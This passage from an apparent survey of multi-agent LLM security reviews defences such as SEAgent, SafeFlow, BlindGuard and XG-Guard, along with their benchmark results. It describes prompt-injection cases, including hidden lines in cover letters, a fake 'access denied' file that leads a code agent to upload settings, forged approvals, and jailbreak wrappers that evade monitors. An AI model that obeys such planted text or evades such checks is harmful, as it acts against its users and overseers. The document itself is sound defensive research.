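| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Proving that the labels were genuine made the final harm worse under every harness, though only slightly under OpenClaw. The team attributes this to proof making a label more persuasive. The label correctly identifies the model but contains no information about the sub-agent's private instructions.

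The paper recommends hiding labels as the most consistent defence because it improved results in 20 of 24 combinations of harness and measure. But it did slightly worse than no defence on final harm under two of the three harnesses. A forced check raised the time per task under OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds and prevented little harm. Under OpenClaw, a safer response reached the orchestrator in only 20% of tasks, so a check often had little evidence to use.

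### Identity, permission and truth

Authentication establishes who sent a message and authorisation establishes what the sender may do, but neither establishes reliability, meaning whether the message is true. In the attack by Triedman and colleagues, the file agent was genuine and had permission to read the file, but its report was false.

Shi and colleagues describe a related problem, the trust-authorisation mismatch. An agent's permissions stay the same throughout a run, while its trustworthiness changes with what it reads. They note that in older systems authorisation often served as a proxy for trust, because people expected an authorised program to behave predictably. Their alternative is to allow an action only if

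$$\frac{T_B \times T_I}{R_P} \ge \theta.$$

Here $T_B$ is the trust in the information behind the agent's decision, $T_I$ is the trust in its intended plan, $R_P$ is the damage the action could do, and $\theta$ is a safety margin. The system blocks the action if the ratio is low, asks a person if it is in a middle range, and otherwise allows it. Once the orchestrator in the hiring example had read the cover letters, $T_B$ would fall. The system might still let it send a summary to Hannah but ask the recruiter before letting it email anyone outside the company. The trust values are hard to set, since someone has to decide how much forty letters from strangers should lower $T_B$.

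Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether the agent will always stay within a fixed set of permissions. Their conclusion that static access control fails for agents goes too far. The proof, which rests on the halting problem, is about predicting what an agent will do, and software can block a forbidden action without predicting it. Hamlen and colleagues' monitor, for example, can protect a boot sector this way.

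### What a reviewer stops and what the executor stops

Many systems have one agent review another's work before the system acts. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) measured what such a reviewer and a check outside the models each contribute.

Their pipeline has four parts. A supervisor, which is ordinary software, passes each task along in a fixed order. A researcher retrieves documents, a validator approves or rejects the task, and an executor makes the change in a database of email records. The researcher and the validator both run the same Gemma 4 model. Before it acts, the executor can apply two checks:

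- The validator's approval must come with a token. The token names the task and the resources it covers, contains a number that works only once, and carries a code that software computes from these details and a secret key. The executor rejects a token that someone has altered, made for another task or already used.
- A separate program must find that the policy permits the action. It receives only the proposed action and the resources involved, and never reads the retrieved documents or the validator's reasons.

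In the hiring example, a token for sending this week's summary to Hannah would not work next week or for another recipient. The policy check would independently look up whether the notification agent may message Hannah.

Safin and colleagues wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran them three times under each of two attacks. In the poisoned-source attack, the researcher agent retrieved a document that contained a forged approval. In the compromised-validator attack, they replaced the validator with a routine that always approved the task.

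| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned source | Off | 0% | 59.3% |
| Poisoned source | On | 0% | 49.1% |
| Compromised validator | Off | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised validator | On | 0% | 0% |

Against the poisoned source, the validator's judgement was enough to stop every unsafe task, even with the executor's checks off, but it also rejected about half of the safe ones. The forged approval was easy to notice, and the validator seems to have rejected tasks because of it without distinguishing well between safe and unsafe ones. The drop from 59.3% to 49.1% reflects variation in the validator's answers, since the executor's checks can only block more tasks.

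When the validator was compromised, the executor's checks provided all the protection, and they worked without anyone having to detect the compromise. With the checks off, the attack success rate was bound to be 100%, because the routine that replaced the validator approved everything without calling a model. Like Muruaga's inserted tool calls, this experiment tests only the barrier around the model.

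The attacker in this test also held the secret key. When Safin and colleagues switched on only the token check, the check made no difference because the attacker could sign valid tokens. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe task. They ran this comparison only once, but the result makes sense because a valid signature shows only that someone with the key approved the action, not that the action is allowed. Tokens should still stop an attacker without the key from forging or reusing an approval, although the experiment did not test this.

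The 0% shows that the executor enforced its policy, not that the policy was right, because the main policy came from the same labels that marked the tasks as safe or unsafe. A second, hand-written policy gave the same result without access to the labels, but the same team wrote it, and it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. A company's policy would cover far more than 13 types of action and would probably have gaps.

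Safin and colleagues added one more call to the model to remove claims of prior approval before the validator read the text. This reduced the share of safe tasks blocked from 49.1% to 7.4%. The validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped them. This seems a good way to divide the work, since a mistake by the model that cleans the text makes the system somewhat less useful but does not let an unsafe action through. Subtler false claims of approval would be harder to remove.

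### Rules about the route to a tool

The executor's policy applies to one action at a time, so it cannot account for how a request reached the executor. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system whose rules cover the request's whole route. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which the rules apply to every agent and no agent can change them.

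Before a run, someone labels the components:

| Component | Labels |
|---|---|
| Tool | What it acts on (local data, an external service or a physical device); whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether its output is trusted; whether its output is personal |
| Agent | Trusted or unverified |
| Database | Trusted or unverified; general or personal |

Users have no labels of this kind. They appear as starting points in the graph, and SEAgent keeps each user's history separate.

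During the run, SEAgent draws a graph of how information moves. It adds an arrow when a user instructs an agent, an agent messages another agent or calls a tool, or a tool or database returns a result. By step 6 of the hiring example, the graph contains this route:

```
applicant query --> database agent --> orchestrator --> notification agent --> Slack
```

Before each tool call, the software compares the graph with its rules. One of them, in simplified form, is:

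```
DENY    unverified agent A --> (any steps) --> tool B
WHEN    B is of moderate or high sensitivity
```

Ji and colleagues demonstrate the rule with a household system. The user installs a search agent from an outside supplier, and its hidden instructions make it send the smart-lock agent a request to unlock the front door. The search agent cannot use the lock, but the lock agent can, and it tries to carry out the request. SEAgent detects the route from the unverified search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool and blocks the call. A permission table for the lock agent alone would not have blocked the call, because that agent is trusted and is meant to unlock doors.

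Attacks never succeeded against SEAgent on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, which Peters-Gill and colleagues later adapted, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent. But both benchmarks use a single agent. The only evidence that SEAgent protects systems with several agents comes from case studies like the one with the lock.

The evidence on false alarms has a similar gap. With a single agent, SEAgent wrongly flagged no tasks that used one or two tools and about 5% of those that used three or more. Ji and colleagues also ran a multi-agent benchmark of travel and mortgage tasks, but they did not enforce rules there because a language model simulated the tools. The benchmark showed that SEAgent's bookkeeping takes little time (a rule check averaged less than a hundredth of a second), but it did not measure how often the rules would interrupt a team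 of agents.

The 5% came from just two cases in which the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid such alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the same label would also let a planted instruction through.

The hiring example has this problem too. Another of SEAgent's rules blocks a sensitive action after an agent reads unverified outside content. Strangers write the cover letters, so they should be labeled unverified. If the company also rates the Slack tool as moderately sensitive, the rule will block the summary every week. If the company instead labels the applications as trusted, a hidden line in one will never trigger the rule. A specific exception for messages to Hannah would work better, and it is possible because SEAgent's rules can also check a call's arguments.

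Two design choices limit SEAgent's protection. It allows any action that no rule matches, so it does not stop a route that the rule writers did not foresee. When a rule requires asking the user, the user can choose to allow the pattern permanently, so a recruiter tired of being asked could remove a useful rule with one click.

### Policies learned from past runs

Someone has to write SEAgent's rules and check its labels. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, derived rules from observed behaviour instead. Their software works as follows:

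1. During a trial period, people use the agents normally while the software records every tool call, its input, its length and its timing.
2. The software draws a graph of the recorded calls. It adds an arrow from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one run.
3. It groups similar inputs for each tool. For each group $k$ it writes a rule $R_k$, which combines a text pattern with limits on numbers such as the time of day.
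4. After the trial period, it allows a call only if the graph contains the path to that tool and the input satisfies at least one of the rules $R_1, \dots, R_K$.

One learned policy lets a research agent read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, a window taken from log times. The paper describes the policy's file pattern as limiting the agent to text files in two folders, but the printed pattern ends with an alternative that accepts any path without spaces, so the agent could read almost any text file. A person reviewing the policy could spot this, which is an advantage of readable rules over a learned classifier.

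Abaev and colleagues tested the method on two multi-agent applications, a research assistant and an IT support service, with 60 harmless runs of each as training data. The learned policies caught 18 of 20 violations and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 harmless runs. They also flagged 6 more harmless requests in which the model had made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. The paper reasonably counts these separately, but from the user's point of view, 14 of 80 harmless requests (17.5%) were rejected or flagged.

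Twenty violations is a small sample, and some were easy to detect. The examples for the research assistant include a malformed email address and a year in the future, which an ordinary input check would catch. Both missed violations were in the IT support service, where users describe their problems in free text. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that text patterns cannot reliably distinguish harmless instructions from malicious ones in such text.

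The method assumes that nobody misuses the agents during the trial period, and the experiment did not test what happens if they are misused. A single run is enough to add an arrow to the graph, so one successful injection in that period could add the attacker's sequence of calls to the policy. If a recruiter regularly sent CVs to a private email address, the software would treat this bad habit as normal too.

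A learned policy can also block legitimate work that is rare. If one run in a hundred needs the translation agent, there is about a 55% chance ($0.99^{60}$) that none of 60 training runs includes it. The policy would then block the first batch of Portuguese applications. Abaev and colleagues attribute half of their false rejections to harmless sequences that differed from the learned ones, and recommend collecting more samples.

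They suggest leaving out rare inputs or having IT staff review them, to keep abnormal behaviour out of the policy. Leaving them out automatically would remove both a one-off attack and the translation agent, because frequency does not show which one the company wants. A reviewer could tell them apart only if they knew what the agents are meant to do. The policies also need updating as the work changes, and the new records can contain misuse just as the original ones can.

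## Experiments on detecting abnormal interaction during a run

An anomaly during a run can be a departure from a written plan or, as in AgentGuardian, from past behaviour. The two standards often give different results. If an agent habitually emails CVs to a private address in breach of the plan, a check against past behaviour would miss it. The same check could flag the first use of a translation agent that the plan permits.

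### Replaying a log against the plan

Conformance checking looks for departures from a model of how a process should run. It comes from process mining, which studies business processes through software event logs. The checker represents the process as a series of steps with a place before and after each one, puts a token in the place before the first step, and replays the log. Each event should take a token from the place before its step and put one in the place after it. If there is no token to take, the checker records a missing token, adds one and continues.

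Suppose the orchestrator in the hiring example passes on the raw applications without summarising them. The log then has five events instead of six:

| Logged event | Takes a token from | Token there? | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request applications | Start | Yes | Requested |
| Query the database | Requested | Yes | Queried |
| Return the records | Queried | Yes | Records returned |
| Pass text to the notification agent | Summary written | No | Handed over |
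| Send on Slack | Handed over | Yes | Sent |

One token was missing from "summary written" and one was left over in "records returned". Together they show that the run skipped the summary. A monitor that enforces the plan would have stopped the run at the fourth event, but the replay continues past the fault, so it also shows whether the rest of the run was normal.

Other faults leave different signs. An email to an outside address matches no step in the plan. If the orchestrator requests the applications 40 times, 39 of the requests have no token. A single harmless retry also has no token, unless the plan includes a loop. The simplest form of replay compares only event names, so the checker needs an extra test on the recipient field to detect a message sent to anyone other than Hannah.

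In 2005, Wil van der Aalst and Ana Karla de Medeiros proposed using process mining to search audit trails for security violations, from network intrusions to fraud. Their method can work out a process model from logs of acceptable past cases, then replay new cases against it. With a model learned this way, a mismatch means only that a case is unlike earlier ones.

The glowing summary replays perfectly against either kind of model, so a monitor could detect it only if it examined the text of the messages.

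### Judging messages and whole paths

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, describe a monitor that examines both the route and the text. Before the run, it draws a graph of every permitted connection between agents and tools. During the run, it draws a second graph from the trace, in which each message or tool call is an edge labelled with its time and content. It then works as follows:

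1. Rules check whether each agent may use the tool it calls.
2. Language models judge the content. IBM's Granite Guardian checks agents for invented tool calls and for jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety rules). LlamaFirewall, another safety tool, checks the messages between them for prompt injection.
3. If a judge finds a fault, the monitor raises an alert about that single agent, tool or message.
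4. The monitor also compares the route with a library of attack paths, which are sequences that can do harm even if each step looks harmless.
5. If the route matches, the judges check it again with a lower threshold for suspicion. If they still find nothing, a person decides.

For SentinelAgent, a language model drafts the lists of normal and attack paths from the system's configuration, and security experts correct them. He et al. considered treating every path outside the normal list as an attack but expected too many false positives, so SentinelAgent is less strict than a conformance checker.

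One of the paper's two case studies shows why checking routes alone is not enough to detect an attack. An email assistant has a classifier, a summariser and a responder. An attacker sends an email asking the assistant to forward a message with a malicious link to someone else, and the responder does so. The route runs from the inbox to the classifier, the responder and the sending tool, as it does for every ordinary automatic reply. The paper lists the step from classifier to responder as one sign of the attack, but that step would appear in harmless runs too. Only the content and the recipient distinguish the attack from an ordinary reply. The responder's standing instructions also allowed it to forward emails "if necessary", a fault that a reviewer could have found before the run.

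The other case study uses Magentic-One, the system that Triedman and colleagues attacked with false error reports. A text file contains a fake "access denied" message saying that the only way to read the file is to run it as a program. In the printed trace, the file also seems to include a made-up conversation in which the user approves running it. The code agent runs the program, which uploads a settings file to an outside server.

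According to He and colleagues, SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both case studies. They don't report the number of runs, the detection rate or the false positive rate, so the paper shows that the design can work but not how often it does. They also assume that nobody compromises the monitor, though they acknowledge that its language models can make mistakes and are vulnerable to adversarial text.

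### How researchers test graph detectors

Four other detectors have much more numerical evidence, but it comes from a simpler kind of system. In most of the tests, a group of agents, some of them attackers, answers the same question and exchanges answers over several rounds. The questions come from three standard sets: CSQA (common sense), MMLU (exam subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

The tests use three kinds of attack. In prompt injection, researchers rewrite an attacking agent's standing instructions so that the agent argues for a wrong answer. This differs from the attack in the hiring example, which used a hidden line in a document. Tool attacks try to get agents to misuse tools, and memory attacks put false information into an agent's memory.

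The agents are connected in one of four ways, or topologies. In a chain, each agent passes its answer to the next. In a tree, the links branch. In a star, one central agent is linked to all the others, which have no links to each other. In a random graph, the links have no fixed pattern.

The attack success rate also has a different meaning here. It is the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly after a given round. Because ordinary wrong answers count, the rate can be well above zero even when a defence works perfectly.

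### G-Safeguard: learning from labelled attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, train a detector on recorded conversations in which they have marked the attackers. After each round, software turns every agent's replies into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and does the same for the messages between agents. A graph neural network then updates each agent's vector using those of the agents that send it messages. For a single round of conversation, the update is

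$$h_i^{(l)} = \text{COMB}\Big(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \text{AGGR}\big\{\psi(h_j^{(l-1)}, e_{ij}) : j \in N(i)\big\}\Big).$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for agent $i$ after $l$ updates, and $N(i)$ is the set of agents that send messages to agent $i$. The vector $e_{ij}$ summarises the messages between agents $i$ and $j$. The function $\psi$ combines a neighbour's vector with those messages, AGGR merges the results across neighbours, and COMB combines the merged result with the agent's own vector.

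After one update, an agent's vector depends on its direct neighbours, and after two it also depends on their neighbours. This lets the network use the context of a reply, such as whether an agent changed its answer to match a neighbour's. A final function converts each agent's vector into a probability that the agent is under attack. If the probability is high, G-Safeguard removes the agent's outgoing links so that other agents no longer receive its messages.

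Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents and tested it with five models. In one test, DeepSeek-V3 agents connected in a star network answered MMLU questions. Without G-Safeguard, the attack success rate rose from 6.7% at the start to 45.8% after three rounds. The rate after three rounds was 7.3% with G-Safeguard.

G-Safeguard did not always help. When agents running Claude 3.5 Haiku faced tool attacks, the rate after three rounds was 3 to 8 percentage points higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four topologies. In the star topology, for example, it was 25.0% with G-Safeguard and 16.7% without.

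G-Safeguard can also work on larger groups than it was trained on. After training on groups of eight agents, it reduced the attack success rate in a group of 65 from 50.8% to 11.5% after three rounds, and in a group of 80 from 22.8% to 2.2%.

G-Safeguard is less able to handle new kinds of attack. In a later test, when trained on prompt injection and used against memory attacks, it separated attackers from normal agents only slightly better than chance, although it did so almost perfectly when its training included memory attacks. A company would therefore need labelled examples of the attacks it expects, and real examples are rare.

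### BlindGuard: learning from normal runs only

*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for labelled attacks by training a detector on normal conversations. The detector uses three vectors for each agent: the agent's own reply, the average reply of its neighbours, and the average for the whole group. A small neural network combines them into a single vector $z_i$.

To create something for the network to detect, the software adds random noise to the vectors of some normal agents. Training then pushes the altered agents' vectors away from the others. During a run, the anomaly score of agent $i$ is

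$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{sim}(z_i, z_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower the more they differ. The minus sign makes the score higher for agents that are less like the group.

Suppose three of four agents have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the fourth. Each of the three similar agents scores $-(1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = -0.725$. The fourth scores $-(1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = -0.325$, which is the highest, so BlindGuard would flag it first. BlindGuard would do the same if the fourth were the only normal agent and the other three were attackers who agreed on a wrong answer, so the method depends on most of the group being normal.

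Miao and colleagues measure detection with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of attackers caught against the share of normal agents wrongly flagged as the flagging threshold changes. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen attacker gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal agent. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC does not depend on how common attackers are, so when attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if AUROC is high.

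The published AUROC figures were probably calculated from the agents BlindGuard flagged, not from its full ranking. Every test had exactly three attackers, and BlindGuard always flagged the three agents with the highest scores. Miao and colleagues do not give the group size for their main tests, but nearly all their figures fit this calculation for 60 runs with eight agents each. If so, an AUROC of 80% means that BlindGuard flagged 75% of the attackers and 15% of the normal agents, and would have cut off an average of three normal agents in every four runs.

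BlindGuard's advantage is clearest against unfamiliar attacks. When the training data contained no memory attacks, its AUROC was 73% to 79%, compared with 60% to 64% for G-Safeguard. BlindGuard added about two seconds to a run of about half a minute.

Miao and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by giving the attackers the correct answer and telling them to imitate its reasoning while arguing for the wrong one. AUROC stayed between 76% and 84%, and the attack success rate after three rounds was 21% to 28%. These results are encouraging, but they give no success rate for the same attack without a defence. Imitating the correct reasoning may have made the attackers less persuasive as well as harder to detect.

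### XG-Guard: finding the suspicious words

A single vector for a whole reply can hide a short malicious phrase in a long harmless text. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore compute a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) as well as for each reply. Their detector, XG-Guard, also learns only from normal conversations. It averages all the agents' vectors to find the conversation's theme, then measures how far each reply and each token is from that theme.

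XG-Guard's performance depended heavily on how it combined the two measurements. In a star network under tool attack, its AUROC was 99.1%. This fell to 90.7% without the token scores, and to 47.3%, slightly worse than guessing, with a simple average of the two scores. A few unusual words can distort the theme so much that normal replies look abnormal. XG-Guard avoids this by measuring whether the token scores rise and fall with the scores for whole replies, and reversing the token scores if the two disagree.

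The token scores also give a reviewer some evidence. In the published examples, XG-Guard highlights phrases such as "find the personal details", but it sometimes highlights punctuation marks because their vectors include information from nearby words. Pan and colleagues show only selected examples and do not measure whether the highlights help people judge an alert.

They also compared the three detectors in the same tests. The table covers prompt injection against GPT-4o-mini agents answering CSQA questions. Each cell gives the attack success rate after three rounds, with AUROC in brackets.

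| Topology | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 43.0% | 19.7% (100.0%) | 23.7% (77.8%) | 21.7% (87.1%) |
| Tree | 32.7% | 18.3% (100.0%) | 25.0% (75.1%) | 22.7% (89.8%) |
| Star | 47.0% | 18.3% (100.0%) | 23.3% (83.6%) | 20.7% (91.1%) |
| Random | 38.0% | 18.7% (98.2%) | 25.0% (75.1%) | 25.0% (90.7%) |

G-Safeguard, which was trained on this type of attack, found nearly every attacker, yet the attack success rate was still 18% to 20%. Ordinary mistakes probably account for most of that. XG-Guard detected attackers much better than BlindGuard, but this lowered the attack success rate by at most about three percentage points and made no difference in the random graph. Pan and colleagues write that XG-Guard exceeds 90% AUROC in every setting, but their figures for the chain and the tree are slightly below 90%.

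Better detection had a larger effect against memory attacks. In the star topology, XG-Guard reduced the attack success rate from 26.0% to 0.7%, while BlindGuard reduced it to 12.3%.

Poor detection can be worse than none. In the chain under memory attack, an older general-purpose detector called DOMINANT had an AUROC of 32.9%, meaning it flagged normal agents more often than chance would. Attacks succeeded 40.7% of the time with DOMINANT, compared with 21.3% without any defence, presumably because cutting off normal agents left the attackers with less opposition.

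### Why the centre of a star matters

In the table, the star has the highest attack success rate without a defence. Every message between two outer agents must pass through the centre, so one attacker at the edge can reach the whole group by persuading the central agent. In Miao and colleagues' tests, however, the star had the highest rate without a defence in only three of six sets of attacks.

The same star structure makes containment easier, because nothing can spread further once a detector cuts the centre's outgoing links. BlindGuard also separated attackers from normal agents best in the star in five of the six sets. Miao and colleagues attribute this partly to the centre, where a departure from the rest of the group is easy to detect.

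One of their examples shows that the attack success rate can stay low even when BlindGuard misidentifies the attacker. Asked where an aristocratic fox hunter might live, an attacker at the edge of a star-shaped network sent the central agent a wrong answer. BlindGuard flagged the central agent, which was normal, and cut its outgoing links, which stopped the wrong answer from spreading.

This works for a quiz because the outer agents can still answer on their own. The hiring example is also a star, but cutting off its central orchestrator would end the task, leaving the recruiter safe from the attack but without a summary.

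### SAIGuard: testing a message before delivery

The detectors described so far act after an agent has replied. They can stop the reply from influencing the next round but cannot undo a tool call the agent has already made. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each message before the recipient acts on it.

The system represents each agent's role, memory, tools and history as a vector. It adds the new message to the recipient's vector, then runs a graph neural network in which each layer stands for one round of communication. The network roughly predicts how the message would change each agent and the group as a whole, but it does not reproduce what the language models would write.

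A second network, trained only on normal runs, tries to reconstruct the predicted vectors. It should do this well for familiar patterns and badly for unfamiliar ones, so a large reconstruction error is a warning sign. The threshold comes from the errors in normal runs:

$$\tau = m + k \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}.$$

Here $m$ is the median error, and MAD is the median distance of the errors from $m$. The number 1.4826 puts MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation if the errors follow a bell curve, and $k$ sets how tolerant the check is. SAIGuard has one threshold for single agents and another for the whole group, and it flags a message if any agent's error or the group's error exceeds its threshold.

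Suppose five normal runs give errors of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8. The median is 3 and the MAD is 1, so with $k = 3$ the threshold is about 7.4. SAIGuard uses medians so that an unusual value like 8 hardly affects the threshold. However, it would flag the run with that error even though the run was normal. Raising $k$ to 4 would avoid this false alarm but would also let through any attack with an error below about 8.9.

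Unlike a rule that always flags three agents, this threshold allows a run with no alarms. False alarms can still become more frequent as the group grows, because one high error is enough to trigger an alarm. If each of eight agents independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm on each message, SAIGuard would wrongly flag nearly 8% of messages.

The argument for checking the whole group comes from a pilot with six agents. A tool attack on one agent changed no single agent's state by more than 3.0% but changed the combined state by 51.8%. This suggests that an attack that is hard to detect at any one agent can be easier to detect across the group. The size of the difference depends on how the software combines the agents' vectors, so it does not mean that the attack did 17 times as much harm to the group.

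SAIGuard blocks any message from outside that it flags. If someone has altered a message between two agents, SAIGuard discards it and has the sender write it again. Neither response cuts off an agent, so the orchestrator in the hiring example could keep working. Shi and colleagues report that SAIGuard lowers attack success, preserves the agents' usefulness and outperforms defences that isolate agents. Rewriting the message helps only if the sender has not been compromised. An orchestrator that has already accepted an instruction from a cover letter may write the same message again.

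### How far the results apply to working systems

If the groups had eight agents, three attackers made up 37.5% of each group, and compromised agents are surely much rarer in ordinary business use. The detectors that always flagged three agents were also given the number of attackers, which no company would know. In a run without an attack, they would raise three false alarms.

When Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard without attackers, the group's accuracy hardly changed. On one set of questions, it was 90.0% without a defence and 88.3% to 90.0% with BlindGuard. If BlindGuard flagged three agents in these runs too, the result shows that a group can lose three members and still answer quiz questions by majority vote. The hiring example has no spare agents, so removing the database agent would leave nothing to summarise.

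They also tried a fixed threshold, which let the number of flags vary. Against prompt injection, the results were similar to those with three flags, except in the star graph, where the attack success rate was 27.0% instead of 22.0%. Against memory attacks in the random graph, the attack success rate was 15.0% instead of 8.7%. The paper does not report how many normal agents the threshold flagged, which a company would most need to know before using it.

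Some evidence comes from groups with a smaller share of attackers. BlindGuard reduced the success rate of memory attacks from 29.5% to 5.6% in groups of 20 agents, and from 20.9% to 3.8% in groups of 50. If there were three attackers, as in the other tests, they would make up 15% and 6% of these groups. But the success rates measure how far the attack spread, not how many normal agents BlindGuard cut off.

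The models are also old: most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, and some used DeepSeek-V3 and small Qwen models. A detector's benefit depends on how easily the remaining agents believe a wrong answer. With Qwen3-8B agents in a random graph, prompt injection reached 75.3% of the agents without a defence and 46.0% with BlindGuard, even though BlindGuard's AUROC was similar to its AUROC with GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may resist the attackers' arguments better, which would reduce the detectors' benefit, or they may produce attacks that are harder to tell from normal replies.

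The papers overlap in authors and test design, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Rui Miao and Yixin Liu worked on BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard, and all three take much of their test design from G-Safeguard. Limited real-world applicability is a common weakness in the field. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, rated 85 papers on agent security from 0 to 5 on four measures of quality, and real-world applicability had the lowest average, at 2.9.

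Differences between normal agents are probably the largest obstacle. Even when all the agents had the same job, BlindGuard sometimes mistook a difference in style for an attack. On one question about the chance that a pupil would have to hand in his homework, it tended to flag normal agents that formatted the calculation unusually or added their own assumption. It could also miss attackers that stayed on topic and raised plausible doubts about such things as the teacher's mood.

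Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on groups whose agents had different roles, and it identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy. However, those agents still answered questions from CSQA and MMLU, so their replies had a lot in common. In the hiring example, the database agent returns forty CVs, the orchestrator writes a page of prose, and the notification agent replies that it has sent a message. The notification agent would look abnormal every week compared with the other two. Comparing its replies with its own from earlier weeks would make more sense, but its first report of a failed delivery would then look abnormal too.

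## Tracing data across agents and choosing where to inspect

A leak can also consist entirely of messages that look normal. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to read a configuration file, extract its login token and email the token to an outside address. One agent reads the file, a second rewrites the contents, and a third drafts the email. Each step could be part of ordinary technical support, and only the whole sequence shows that the token is about to leave the company.

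The two-state automaton for private data would block this email and every later external message. Taint tracking can be more selective. It attaches a label, called a taint, to sensitive or untrusted data and carries that label from step to step, so a monitor can distinguish an email that depends on the file from one that doesn't. CaMeL does something similar for the values in its programs, and SafeFlow does so for messages between agents that communicate in ordinary language.

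### Following the credential

SafeFlow handles the request like this:

1. A language model, helped by keyword matching and a list of tool types, labels the request. The labels here are "sensitive read", "credential access" and "external send".
2. A planning model divides the request into reading, rewriting and sending. Ordinary software draws a graph of the tasks, messages and tool calls, and copies the labels along every delegation and message.
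3. For each step, a language model fills in a fixed form that lists the active labels, the words that support them and any risky action that may follow.
4. Software lets low-risk steps run but holds back the email, because nobody can undo it once it has gone.
5. Software applies fixed rules to the whole path. A credential has reached an external send, so it discards the email and records the path for a reviewer.

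SafeFlow's default policy has seven labels. Two mark protected data, four mark risky actions (sending data out, running code, running privileged commands and making destructive changes), and one marks text that could take control of the planner. SafeFlow releases a held action only if the task needs it, its target is authorised and no blocking rule applies.

Labelling, planning and filling in the forms depend on language models, so they can vary between runs. Copying labels, holding back actions and applying the rules are deterministic. Because a model cannot remove a label or release an action, an attacker gains less by getting it to treat an email as harmless. But a model can still fail to add a label, and the rules will then be applied correctly to incomplete information.

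SafeFlow's default rules would need changes for the hiring example. They treat both posts and emails as external sending, so SafeFlow would probably block the weekly summary to Hannah unless the company first registered internal messages as a separate action. Another default rule blocks untrusted text from reaching a planner. The orchestrator reads the cover letters itself, so it would have to leave the summary to an agent that does no planning.

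### How many attacks SafeFlow blocks

Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on 110 cases from each of four benchmarks: ASB (prompt injection), AgentHarm (harmful use of tools), RedCode (risky code) and SafeArena (harmful tasks on websites). They compared it with an undefended system and three existing defences, of which GuardAgent did best on average.

| Benchmark | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: GuardAgent | Attack success: SafeFlow | False positives: SafeFlow |
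|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 71.8% | 38.2% | 11.8% | 4.6% |
| AgentHarm | 62.7% | 20.9% | 12.7% | 6.1% |
| RedCode | 68.2% | 27.3% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| SafeArena | 74.5% | 23.6% | 17.3% | 5.6% |
| Average | 69.3% | 27.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% |

SafeFlow completed about 91% of harmless tasks, compared with 95% for the undefended system, and added several model calls to each run.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from tracing data across agents. Dai and colleagues separated the cases in which one agent's view was enough to show the danger from those in which the danger appeared only across several agents. SafeFlow's average lead over GuardAgent was 14.0 percentage points in the first group and 15.6 in the second. If the tracing were the main advantage, the second figure should be much larger. (The breakdown also needs some caution. For another defence, AegisLLM, it gives a higher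 attack success rate in both groups than the main results give overall.)

The ablation tests, which remove one part of the system at a time, give stronger support for tracing. Removing label propagation increased the attack success rate more than any other change on all four benchmarks. When only three of the seven labels could pass between agents, 22.8% of attacks succeeded. Propagation may help even when one agent can see the danger, because the label still has to get from the request to the final action.

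SafeFlow also performed better when the model filling in the forms had all the upstream information instead of only local information. The share of harmful workflows in which it reconstructed the dangerous path rose from 63.5% to 89.2%, and the attack success rate fell from 25.4% to 12.4%.

When Dai and colleagues added jailbreak wrappers, which rephrase or surround the harmful requests, the attack success rate against SafeFlow rose to between 19.1% and 32.3%, depending on the wrapper. The rate for the undefended system was 74.1% to 85.5%. The wrappers do not change the rules, so they presumably work by making the models miss evidence. Attacks designed to hide labels, split the work differently or disguise the tool succeeded 20.9% to 24.5% of the time.

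The test workflows had only 3 to 10 nodes. In a longer run, more and more messages would depend on something sensitive, a problem called label creep. SafeFlow keeps labels until it releases an action, so its false positive rate would probably rise, but the experiments did not measure this.

### Missing labels and hidden sources

SafeFlow can miss a leak if a label or an arrow is missing. Suppose the database agent saves the applications to a shared folder and the notification agent later picks up the file. If the monitor does not record that connection, the graph contains a read and a send with no path between them. If a record of authorisation is missing, SafeFlow instead holds back a legitimate message.

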